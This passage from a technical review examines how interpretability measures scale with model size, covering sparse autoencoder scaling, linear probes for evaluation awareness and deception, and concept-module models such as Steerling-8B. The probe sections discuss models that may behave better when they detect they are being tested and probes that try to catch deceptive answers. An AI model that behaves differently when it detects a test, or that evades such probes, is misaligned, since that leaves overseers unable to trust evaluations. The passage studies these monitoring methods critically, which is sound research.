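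Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents in this way, but some of their evidence suggests they don't. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Real features probably vary in intensity, which would produce this kind of variation. If latents finely covered a manifold, many of them should also have nearly parallel directions, but few did in the autoencoders they examined from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

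The value of $\alpha$ is harder to establish. Michaud and colleagues measured how often the latents in two Gemma Scope autoencoders were active, and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They read these as values of $\alpha$, but the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. The measurement therefore doesn't show which regime applies.

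In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the geometry of activations predicts the scaling curve. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. At each layer they estimated the scaling exponent, which measures how fast error falls as the dictionary grows, and the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations. The exponent varied considerably between layers. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of this variation.

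Since geometry changes gradually with depth, this could be a coincidence between two quantities that both vary smoothly across layers. Zaher and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on held-out blocks of adjacent layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the exponents in these blocks with an $R^2$ of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any formula based on depth alone. This is a stronger out-of-sample test than most internal observables have passed, but it only covers new layers of the same model and doesn't show whether the predictions hold for a larger one.

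The exponents come from little data. Most layers had autoencoders of only two dictionary sizes, which is too few to test whether the curve is a power law. The larger dictionaries also had different training budgets, which could affect the slope.

Zaher and colleagues trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature only 9 percent. Curvature mattered more for the error left by the largest dictionary, which was almost zero on flat manifolds. A few latents can add up only to points in a flat subspace, and a curved surface bends away from any flat approximation. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, a point at distance $s$ along the arc from the point of tangency lies about $s^2/2r$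 from the tangent line.

### Error that larger dictionaries leave

The floor in the fitted laws is surprising because, as Gao and colleagues note, a sufficiently large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, even with $k = 1$, by having a latent for every direction. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure. With the noise exponent of 0.04, increasing the number of latents 128-fold would remove only 18 percent of the error, which would be hard to distinguish from a floor in any practical experiment. The curvature of manifolds could have a similar effect, and Zaher and colleagues claim only that the error it causes shrinks slowly over the sizes they could train.

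Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a law with a limit on explained variance. For Llama-3.1 8B at $k = 32$, they estimated the limit at 0.760, and their best autoencoder reached 0.720. At their largest training budget, successive doublings of the dictionary removed about 8, 7 and 6 percent of the unexplained variance. Under a power law with no such limit, each doubling would remove the same percentage. But the largest dictionary was still improving noticeably with more training, so insufficient training may account for part of the slowdown.

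The limit is not a fixed property of the language model either. A different type of autoencoder, with about 100 active latents per token instead of 32, explained 0.763 of the variance at the same layer, slightly more than the supposed limit.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction error. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. One might expect the difficult tokens to change as dictionaries grow if the error consisted mainly of rare features that larger dictionaries would eventually include. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its length. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part a linear function can't predict may be a different kind of error. Zaher and colleagues cite evidence that this nonlinear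 part stays roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the dictionary grows tenfold.

They also cite evidence that replacing activations with their reconstructions can raise the language model's loss several times as much as adding random errors of the same size. A low squared error therefore does not guarantee that the missing part is unimportant.

### Whether latents count features

Researchers choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder, so that number doesn't measure how many features a language model has. The number of latents that activate isn't a reliable count either. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, the share of latents that were inactive across 10 million tokens rose from 2 percent in the smallest to 65 percent in the largest. Yet even the largest had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.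 The count also depends on the training method, since only 7 percent of the latents in OpenAI's largest autoencoder were inactive.

Active latents also don't correspond to features one to one. A single latent for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Such splitting might reveal finer distinctions that the language model makes, but it can happen without them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on data generated from two clusters, in which the training objective can favour more than two latents.

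Sparsity can also distort the meaning of a latent. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with L and another represents the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the "lion" latent includes the direction for the initial L, the first latent can stay inactive on "lion", and the reconstruction is the same with one fewer active latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this in trained autoencoders, more often in wider and sparser ones. Conversely, a dictionary that is too small can lower its error by merging features that often occur together.

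One way to handle splitting is to count only new latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares each latent in a larger dictionary with every latent in a smaller one. A latent counts as novel if its direction is not similar to any of them, and otherwise as a refinement of something in the smaller dictionary. The number of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold. The paper also trains a second autoencoder on the latent directions to break them into components.

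*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives more reason to think that a stable set of features exists. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, larger dictionaries approximately recover more of the most common underlying features. It also predicts that some features in small dictionaries will reappear in every larger one. The count of these persistent features would still depend on a similarity threshold and the training data, but much less on the size of any one dictionary. Researchers could test whether larger models represent more features by repeating this count across a family of language models, using the same text and training recipe for every autoencoder. This would be a better test than comparing reconstruction errors.

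## Linear probes for evaluation awareness and deception

With a linear probe, researchers choose a variable and look for a direction that tracks it, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns many directions that researchers must then interpret. Two variables matter especially for AI safety. One is whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use, since a model that can tell the difference, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave better during tests. The other is whether the model is answering deceptively. Bayes' rule gives a probe for belief states a correct target for every input, but for evaluation awareness and deception, researchers have to supply labelled examples, and the resulting scaling trend can depend on which examples they choose.

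### Building and scoring a probe

The simplest probe is a difference of means. Take $n$ pairs of prompts in which $x_i^+$ resembles a test and $x_i^-$ resembles ordinary use. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, the probe direction and the score of a new prompt $x$ are

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i^+)-h_\ell(x_i^-)\right], \qquad s_\ell(x) = \frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

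*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator.

Probe scores have no natural scale, so researchers usually measure how well the scores rank prompts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three test prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and three ordinary prompts score 4, 1 and 0. The test prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Reversing the probe direction would give 0.22. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

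Like the loss, AUROC has the same definition and the same chance level at every model size. But a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position and a set of examples, and each choice can affect the AUROC differently in small and large models.

### The claimed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, which would allow forecasts for larger models. They describe a study of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. For every layer of each model, they built a difference-of-means probe from a contrast set of 203 items, then tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as testing or deployment. Each model's score was

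$$A = \max_\ell\left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\right|.$$

This score rose with model size, but Chaudhary and colleagues report no exponent, goodness of fit or prediction for a model left out of the fit. They name only ten models across the four families, with more than two sizes only for Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, is the one on which one would test a curve fitted to the smaller ones, but they describe it as an outlier from the family's trend.

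They also excluded the Qwen 2.5 models, whose scores did not rise with size, citing possible contamination, meaning that the models might have seen test material during training. The unusual scores were part of the reason for the exclusion, so the decision is hard to separate from the result.

The score can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail to fit it. A probe that ranks prompts backwards can also score as well as one that ranks them correctly. In the small example, AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.22 both give a score of 0.28. A backwards ranking does show that a linear function can separate the two groups of prompts. But the direction associated with testing in the contrast set then points towards ordinary use in the test set, which is poor evidence that the probe has found a general representation of being tested.

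Taking the best layer also favours deeper models, but this effect is probably small. With 200 prompts of each kind, an uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.029. If the layers were independent, the best of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B would typically be about 0.06 from 0.5, and the best of the 62 in Gemma 3 27B about 0.07. In a different set of probing tasks, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared accuracy at the best layer with accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference was at most 0.019 on any task.

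### Replications and replies

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same contrast set and 400 test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use:

| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
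|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
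| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

None of the three families shows a steady rise. From 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the Qwen score changed by 0.02, which is less than the sampling error of a single score. In Gemma 2, the score fell with each increase in size. The highest score came from one of the smallest models. These results contradict a law that is supposed to hold across families, but not the individual measurements by Chaudhary and colleagues, who tested generations other than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

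Manek also tested whether contamination made Qwen unusual. Given the first 60 percent of each test prompt, Qwen models produced completions no closer to the originals than those of other model families. All the models also predicted the test prompts less accurately than similar prompts from the same dataset. This is evidence against memorisation of these prompts, although the models' training data may still have included a lot of text about AI testing.

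In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. The most extreme case, Qwen 2.5 14B, has a simpler explanation. Its best probe was at a relative depth of 0.02, which is the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek recorded each hidden state as it entered a layer. By that numbering, the probe received only the embedding of each token, before attention had combined any of them. Averaging its scores over a prompt amounts to giving every vocabulary entry a fixed weight and averaging the weights of the tokens in the prompt. Such a probe can detect that test prompts use different words, but not anything the network has computed about them.

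Probe scores are also poor predictors of what models report. Qwen's 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models had the highest AUROCs in their family but did slightly worse than chance when asked directly. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Yet models were hardly more likely to mention being tested when a prompt had a more test-like probe score. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. But when the researchers pushed activations towards the test-like end of the probe direction, the models they tried this on mentioned testing more often, so the direction can affect what models write.

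In their largest model, the probe worked only in the earliest layers at the last token of the prompt, but it also worked in the middle layers when they averaged over all tokens. A study that probes only the last token could therefore show probe performance declining with model size because of where this model stores the information.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) investigated what such probes detect. Test prompts often have a rigid format, such as a question with four lettered options, while ordinary requests are free-form. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish standard benchmark questions from real user requests, then rewrote some user requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 percent of these as tests. Rewriting requests in formal academic language had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather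 than tone.

When the training data included both formats in both categories, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent. However, the new probe could have learned to tell datasets apart rather than to detect the purpose of a prompt, because its conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and its ordinary prompts from another. Devbunova studied only one model, but the result suggests a reason for irregular trends across model sizes. Models may differ in how prominently they represent format, and a probe for evaluation awareness would pick up those differences.

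### A probe trend that extrapolates

Probe performance can follow a regular curve when researchers control the data more carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. One pair in the truth dataset differs only in whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Such pairs are needed because a classifier that used only the words, without a language model, reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on each of 14 public safety datasets.

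They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using up to a million labels, and measured the probe error, $E = 1-\mathrm{AUROC}$, which is the shortfall from a perfect score. For the seven Qwen 2.5 models on the truth dataset, with $N$ in billions of parameters, the fit was

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14 percent. The other families also followed power laws, but the reduction per doubling ranged from 7 to 24 percent.

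Wu and Wei then fitted the law to at least three of the smallest models in a family and used it to predict the next one. The predictions for both the final error and the learning curves were within 0.02 of the measured value in 72 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a straight line through the two largest fitted models. In one case, they predicted that a probe that reads every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model would overtake a simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

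These are some of the best extrapolation results for any internal observable, but they are less precise than they may seem. The probe error for the 72-billion-parameter model was 0.056, so a prediction off by 0.02 would have a relative error of over a third. The predictions also extend only to the next available size, usually two to four times larger. Probe error also falls during pretraining, so it may mostly follow the loss.

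The number of labels also has a large effect on the apparent trend. For the probe that reads every layer, Wu and Wei fitted

$$E(N,D) = E(N)+\left[0.5-E(N)\right]\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $B = 3{,}400$ for Qwen 2.5 on the truth dataset. With few labels the error stays near 0.5, and it approaches $E(N)$ sooner in larger models. Comparing about 400 labels, roughly what 203 pairs provide, with a million gives:

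| Model size | AUROC with 406 labels | AUROC with 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 72B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The distance from 0.5 grows almost ninefold between the smallest and largest models with 406 labels, but only by about a third with a million. These numbers don't transfer directly to difference-of-means probes, which need fewer labels because they have no weights to fit separately. But the comparison shows how a small fixed dataset can make a variable seem nearly absent from small models when a better-trained probe would recover it.

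Other probe trends don't resemble a power law. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed a fixed middle layer of Pythia models for an association introduced in the prompt. Accuracy was near chance in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but between 0.65 and 0.71 in every model with at least a billion parameters. Because the layer was fixed, choosing among layers can't explain the difference. The results suggest a threshold followed by a plateau, though the same pattern could appear if the probe needs more labels on small models.

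### Deception probes and changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. A linear probe on the last token of the answer distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to show a trend.

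Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child or a robot, and applied the same probes. The mean AUROC was 0.652 at 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Kumar argues that the probes had relied partly on differences in style between honest and false answers, and that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes those differences.

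To test this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data at 4 and 27 billion parameters, then tested the new probes on the other four. The AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the poor result at 27 billion parameters came entirely from narrow training data. However, the second experiment also retested probes trained without the added styles, and they did much better than before on the same four styles:

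| Experiment and training data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain answers | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain answers | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, plain and styled answers | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27 billion parameters, most of the recovery therefore happened without more varied training data, which added only 0.062. Kumar notes that the second experiment used layer 34 of this model instead of layer 27, but doesn't explain the similar gap at 4 billion. The difference between the two sizes disappeared even for probes trained only on plain answers.

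Layer choice could explain much of the original pattern. On plain answers, AUROC was above 0.996 throughout the last 70 percent of every network, so the best layer was picked from many with nearly identical scores. The selected layers were 31, 97, 48 and 44 percent of the way through the four models, in order of size, and the probe at 97 percent was the most robust. Some layers may be much less sensitive to style than others. If so, the four averages reflect an almost arbitrary choice of layer as well as model size. Measuring robustness at every layer would show whether this is the case.

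It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception. Between 29 and 41 percent of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. At both model sizes Kumar checked, the probe distinguished these responses from honest ones as well as it distinguished lies from honest ones. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the condition set by the prompt. It might be detecting an intention to deceive as part of that condition, but it could equally be responding to the instruction itself. Training on several styles doesn't resolve this, since every deceptive example came with an instruction to give a false answer.

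The same probes transferred badly to answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROCs were 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147, so the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the most strongly reversed ranking. But the evaluation-awareness law uses the absolute distance from 0.5, which is 0.283, 0.285, 0.253 and 0.353 for these models. By that measure, the largest model would show the strongest signal.

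### What a change in probe score can mean

Probe scores can rise with model size because larger models have more information about the variable being probed. On Wu and Wei's truth dataset, no probe can reliably recognise a false statement about a soldier's career if the model has no information about the soldier. Larger models store more facts, which probably accounts for part of the fall in error. Repeating the fit using only facts that every model in the family answers correctly would help measure how much. If the error still fell with size, factual knowledge alone would not explain the trend.

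Alternatively, two models may have the same information, but the larger one may encode it more linearly. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one on the same activations can help detect this. If the linear probe improves with model size while the nonlinear one stays constant, the information has become easier to read linearly, but its amount has not increased. Kumar made this comparison for deception, but both probes were nearly perfect on plain answers, so the comparison could not show any change with model size.

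The third possibility is that the probe's training examples match the test examples better in some models than in others. This most likely explains the irregular evaluation-awareness scores, since those probes learned from one kind of prompt and had to classify another. Training a second probe on half of the 400 test prompts and testing it on the other half, at the same layer, would check this directly. If the second probe improved steadily with model size while the original rose and fell, the irregularity would come from the match between the two datasets. Even a steady improvement would not establish evaluation awareness unless evaluation prompts and ordinary prompts had the same range of formats and vocabulary.

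## Training objectives that target internal structure

Researchers use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to look for structure in language models trained only to make good predictions. A developer could instead add the desired structure to the training objective. Guide Labs, a company that builds language models this way, claims that its models become easier to interpret as they get larger, and that the improvement follows scaling laws. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted these laws to small models and extrapolated them to Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-parameter model.

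### Splitting the hidden state into concepts

The company adds a concept module between the last layer and the unembedding. Let $h$ be the final hidden state at one position. A small network turns $h$ into an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts, and each concept has a learned vector $K_i$. A second small network computes activations $u_j$ for 101,196 discovered concepts with vectors $U_j$, which have no labels during training. The module then writes the hidden state as a sum:

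$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_iK_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_jU_j, \qquad \bar{h} = \hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon.$$

The residual $\varepsilon = h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}$ is whatever the concepts leave out. Because the unembedding is linear, the score of token $y$, whose row in the unembedding is $W_y$, splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = s_k+s_u+s_\varepsilon, \qquad s_k = W_y\cdot\hat{k}, \quad s_u = W_y\cdot\hat{u}, \quad s_\varepsilon = W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

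The residual makes up any difference between $h$ and the concepts' contribution, so $\bar{h}$ equals $h$ whatever the concepts contain, and after training, the module leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Even randomly chosen concept vectors would give an exact split, so the split is informative only if the concepts account for most of the prediction. To encourage this, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop part of the residual during training, so that the model can't rely on it.

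The known concepts come from an automated pipeline. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, and a clustering algorithm grouped the nearly 14 million distinct tags. A language model then named the groups and merged near-duplicates. The resulting concepts include academic and commercial publishing. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well candidate names fitted the words most strongly associated with each concept. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written.

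The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A separate network assigned concepts to every passage in the training corpus. A language model rated the network's labels on held-out passages at an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### The training objective

The objective adds three terms to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_r\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_i\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

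Madsen and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and trained two kinds of models with this objective. The autoregressive models predict the next token, as in the rest of the scaling literature. The diffusion models, including Steerling-8B, fill in hidden tokens, and for them $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log probability of those tokens.

The concept loss trains the module to recognise known concepts. Labels apply to whole passages, so the module first combines its activations $k_{c,t}$ over the tokens $t$ of a passage into a probability that concept $c$ appears at least once:

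$$q_c = 1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t}).$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, for example, give 0.64. If $y_c$ is 1 when the passage has the label and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of known concepts, the loss for one passage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\left[y_c\log q_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-q_c)\right].$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct what remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts. It is the squared distance between $\hat{u}$ and this remainder.

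The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating information in the known ones. Stack $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ for $T$ tokens into two matrices, subtract the column means, and call the results $\Phi$ and $\Psi$. With width $d$, and with $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ for the sum of squared entries,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{\lVert\Psi^{\top}\Phi\rVert_F^2}{d^2(T-1)}.$$

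The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network that produces the discovered concepts. They can improve the description of the hidden state, but only the prediction and concept losses can make the transformer produce a hidden state that is easier to describe.

The module predicts concepts poorly early in training, so training often replaces its predictions with the correct concepts, a technique called teacher forcing. For the known concepts, the probability of replacement starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining.

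### The four metrics

Two of the metrics are simply the concept loss and the independence loss on held-out text. A third, concept contribution, measures how much of a token's score comes from concepts rather than from the residual. In terms of the three parts of the score, it is

$$\frac{|s_k|+|s_u|}{|s_k|+|s_u|+|s_\varepsilon|}.$$

The last metric, known concept alignment, tests whether a concept's vector matches its name. Madsen and colleagues multiply each vector $K_c$ by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens represent the named concept.

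The chance values of these metrics are hard to determine. For the concept loss, the separate labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each held-out passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of roughly 0.0023. Steerling-8B's reported loss is 0.002, and three decimal places are too few to determine how much the module improves on guessing.

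The independence loss isn't zero even for independent representations. If $v_k$ and $v_u$ are the average variances per dimension of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, and tokens are independent samples, its expected value is

$$\frac{(T-1)(d\,v_k)(d\,v_u)}{d^2(T-1)} = v_kv_u.$$

The metric can therefore fall because the representations shrink rather than because they become less related. Halving the length of both representations would divide the metric by 16. A trend across model sizes is hard to interpret without knowing the variances.

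Concept contribution has a different problem, because it adds absolute values. If the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the net score comes entirely from the residual, yet the concept contribution is 20/21, or about 0.95. The independence loss discourages systematic cancellation but doesn't rule it out. The metric also counts discovered concepts in full, so a high value doesn't mean that concepts from the labelled library explain the prediction.

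### Trends with compute, parameters and tokens

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, in several sizes at each of four compute budgets. The budgets were somewhat higher for the models with the module. They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets used to fit the interpretability metrics span only a 31-fold range, from $10^{19}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ FLOPs.

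They fitted each metric $m$ in two ways, first as a function of compute $C$ and then as a function of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$m(C) = e \pm AC^{-\beta}, \qquad m(N,D) = e \pm\left(A_NN^{-\alpha}+A_DD^{-\beta}\right).$$

The sign is positive for metrics that should fall and negative for those that should rise, and $e$ is the value at very large scale. All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of models. The table gives $R^2$ for autoregressive models first, then for diffusion models, followed by the forecasts for Steerling-8B:

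| Metric | $R^2$, compute only | $R^2$, parameters and tokens | Forecast, compute only | Forecast, parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.704 / 0.648 | 0.945 / 0.893 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 0.505 / 0.749 | 0.624 / 0.937 | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.630 / 0.496 | 0.784 / 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.557 / 0.637 | 0.926 / 0.933 | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

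Formulas that use compute alone give an $R^2$ between 0.49 and 0.75. Separating parameters from tokens raises it to between 0.62 and 0.95. The second formula has two more adjustable parameters, which would raise $R^2$ somewhat in any case, but it can also distinguish a small model trained on many tokens from a large one trained on few. Two such models may use the same compute and still have quite different scores.

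The concept and independence losses improved mainly with more parameters, and alignment improved mainly with more tokens. Concept contribution depended on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger representation has more room for separate concepts, while more data clarifies what each concept means. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't choose one model size that is best for all four metrics.

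These trends had the same direction in both kinds of models, but the exponents differed. The token exponent for alignment was 0.154 in autoregressive models and 0.346 in diffusion models, and the parameter exponents for the concept loss were 0.093 and 0.427, respectively. The plateaus are also uncertain. The compute formula gives a 90 percent interval of 0 to 3.7 for the independence loss of diffusion models at very large scale, which includes every value reported for Steerling-8B.

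### Forecasting Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest training run in the fit, a much longer extrapolation than most studies of internal observables attempt. Madsen and colleagues predicted a validation loss of 2.61 nats with a Chinchilla-style formula and measured 2.72. A power law without a floor predicted 2.25. The first forecast's error of 0.11 nats is 4 percent of the total loss, but about 14 percent of the part above the fitted floor of 1.94.

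For the interpretability metrics, the company emphasises the forecasts from compute alone. Three of these were close to the measured values, and the independence loss was better than predicted. The formula with the higher $R^2$ on the small models predicted an independence loss of 0.62, but the measured value was two and a half times as high. That formula was also less accurate than compute alone for alignment, so the better fit didn't consistently improve extrapolation.

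In separate experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on at most 30 billion tokens, alignment had already reached about 3.7. Assuming that it would stay there gives an error of 0.07 for Steerling-8B, smaller than the two fitted formulas' errors of 0.10 and 0.20. The clearest success among the forecasts is concept contribution, which was about 0.80 in the smaller model. Assuming no change gives an error of 0.08, while both formulas miss by less than 0.04.

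Steerling-8B differs from the small models in training recipe as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It was trained on a broader mixture of text, with a different schedule for masking tokens. After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, it was trained on another 150 billion in a stage called mid-training. In this stage, Madsen and colleagues changed the independence loss by adding a term that separates the residual from the known concepts.

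The measured independence loss was 1.91 before mid-training, 1.55 after it, and 2.86 after instruction training. The company compared its forecast of 2.16 with the 1.55 measured after mid-training. Had it used the instruction-trained model, the result would have been worse than predicted.

Guide Labs also published its forecasts only after releasing the model. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, dates from February, months before the scaling fits appeared. The fits exclude Steerling-8B, but nobody outside the company could see the forecasts before the model existed. All the measurements also come from Guide Labs. The company has released the model's weights, so other researchers could at least recompute the four metrics for Steerling-8B. Checking the scaling laws would also require the small models, or a new set trained with the same recipe.

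### The cost to ordinary loss scaling

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset to ordinary scaling rather than a growing penalty. The offset is a change in the exponents, not a fixed number of nats. They fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget as a power of compute, and with the module the exponent changed from −0.060 to −0.070 in autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. Taken literally, these fits mean that loss falls faster with the module, so the module would eventually improve predictions.

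Their more likely explanation is that the concept library has the same size in every model, so it adds proportionally more overhead to small ones. The module accounts for about 89 percent of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Part of the steeper improvement therefore comes from this overhead shrinking relative to the model.

The module also affects the choice of model size. In autoregressive models, the best parameter count grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.528}$ without the module and $C^{0.621}$ with it. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would therefore be 38 times larger without the module and 73 times larger with it. The module also lowered the fitted loss floor from 1.86 to 1.19 nats, even though the floor is supposed to estimate the entropy of the text, which the module can't change. These fits are too uncertain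 to predict the module's penalty at 8 billion parameters.

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with other companies' open models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. The result shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but differences in data and design obscure the module's effect. Measuring that effect directly would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and recipe but no module.

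Removing the residual shows most clearly how much performance the model loses by relying on concepts alone. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this forced every prediction to go through concepts, which raised concept contribution to 1 by definition. Validation loss became much worse, and accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best of four endings to a short text, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. The small drop in performance reported for the full system therefore depends on keeping the residual, which the concepts don't explain.

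### Metrics that training optimises

The main objection to these scaling laws is that they describe training losses. Two of the four metrics are terms in the objective, and concept contribution closely follows a third term, the reconstruction loss, because a good reconstruction leaves a small residual. Larger networks usually get better at whatever they are trained to do. Smooth improvement in these metrics is therefore weak evidence that ordinarily trained models organise their representations more clearly as they grow.

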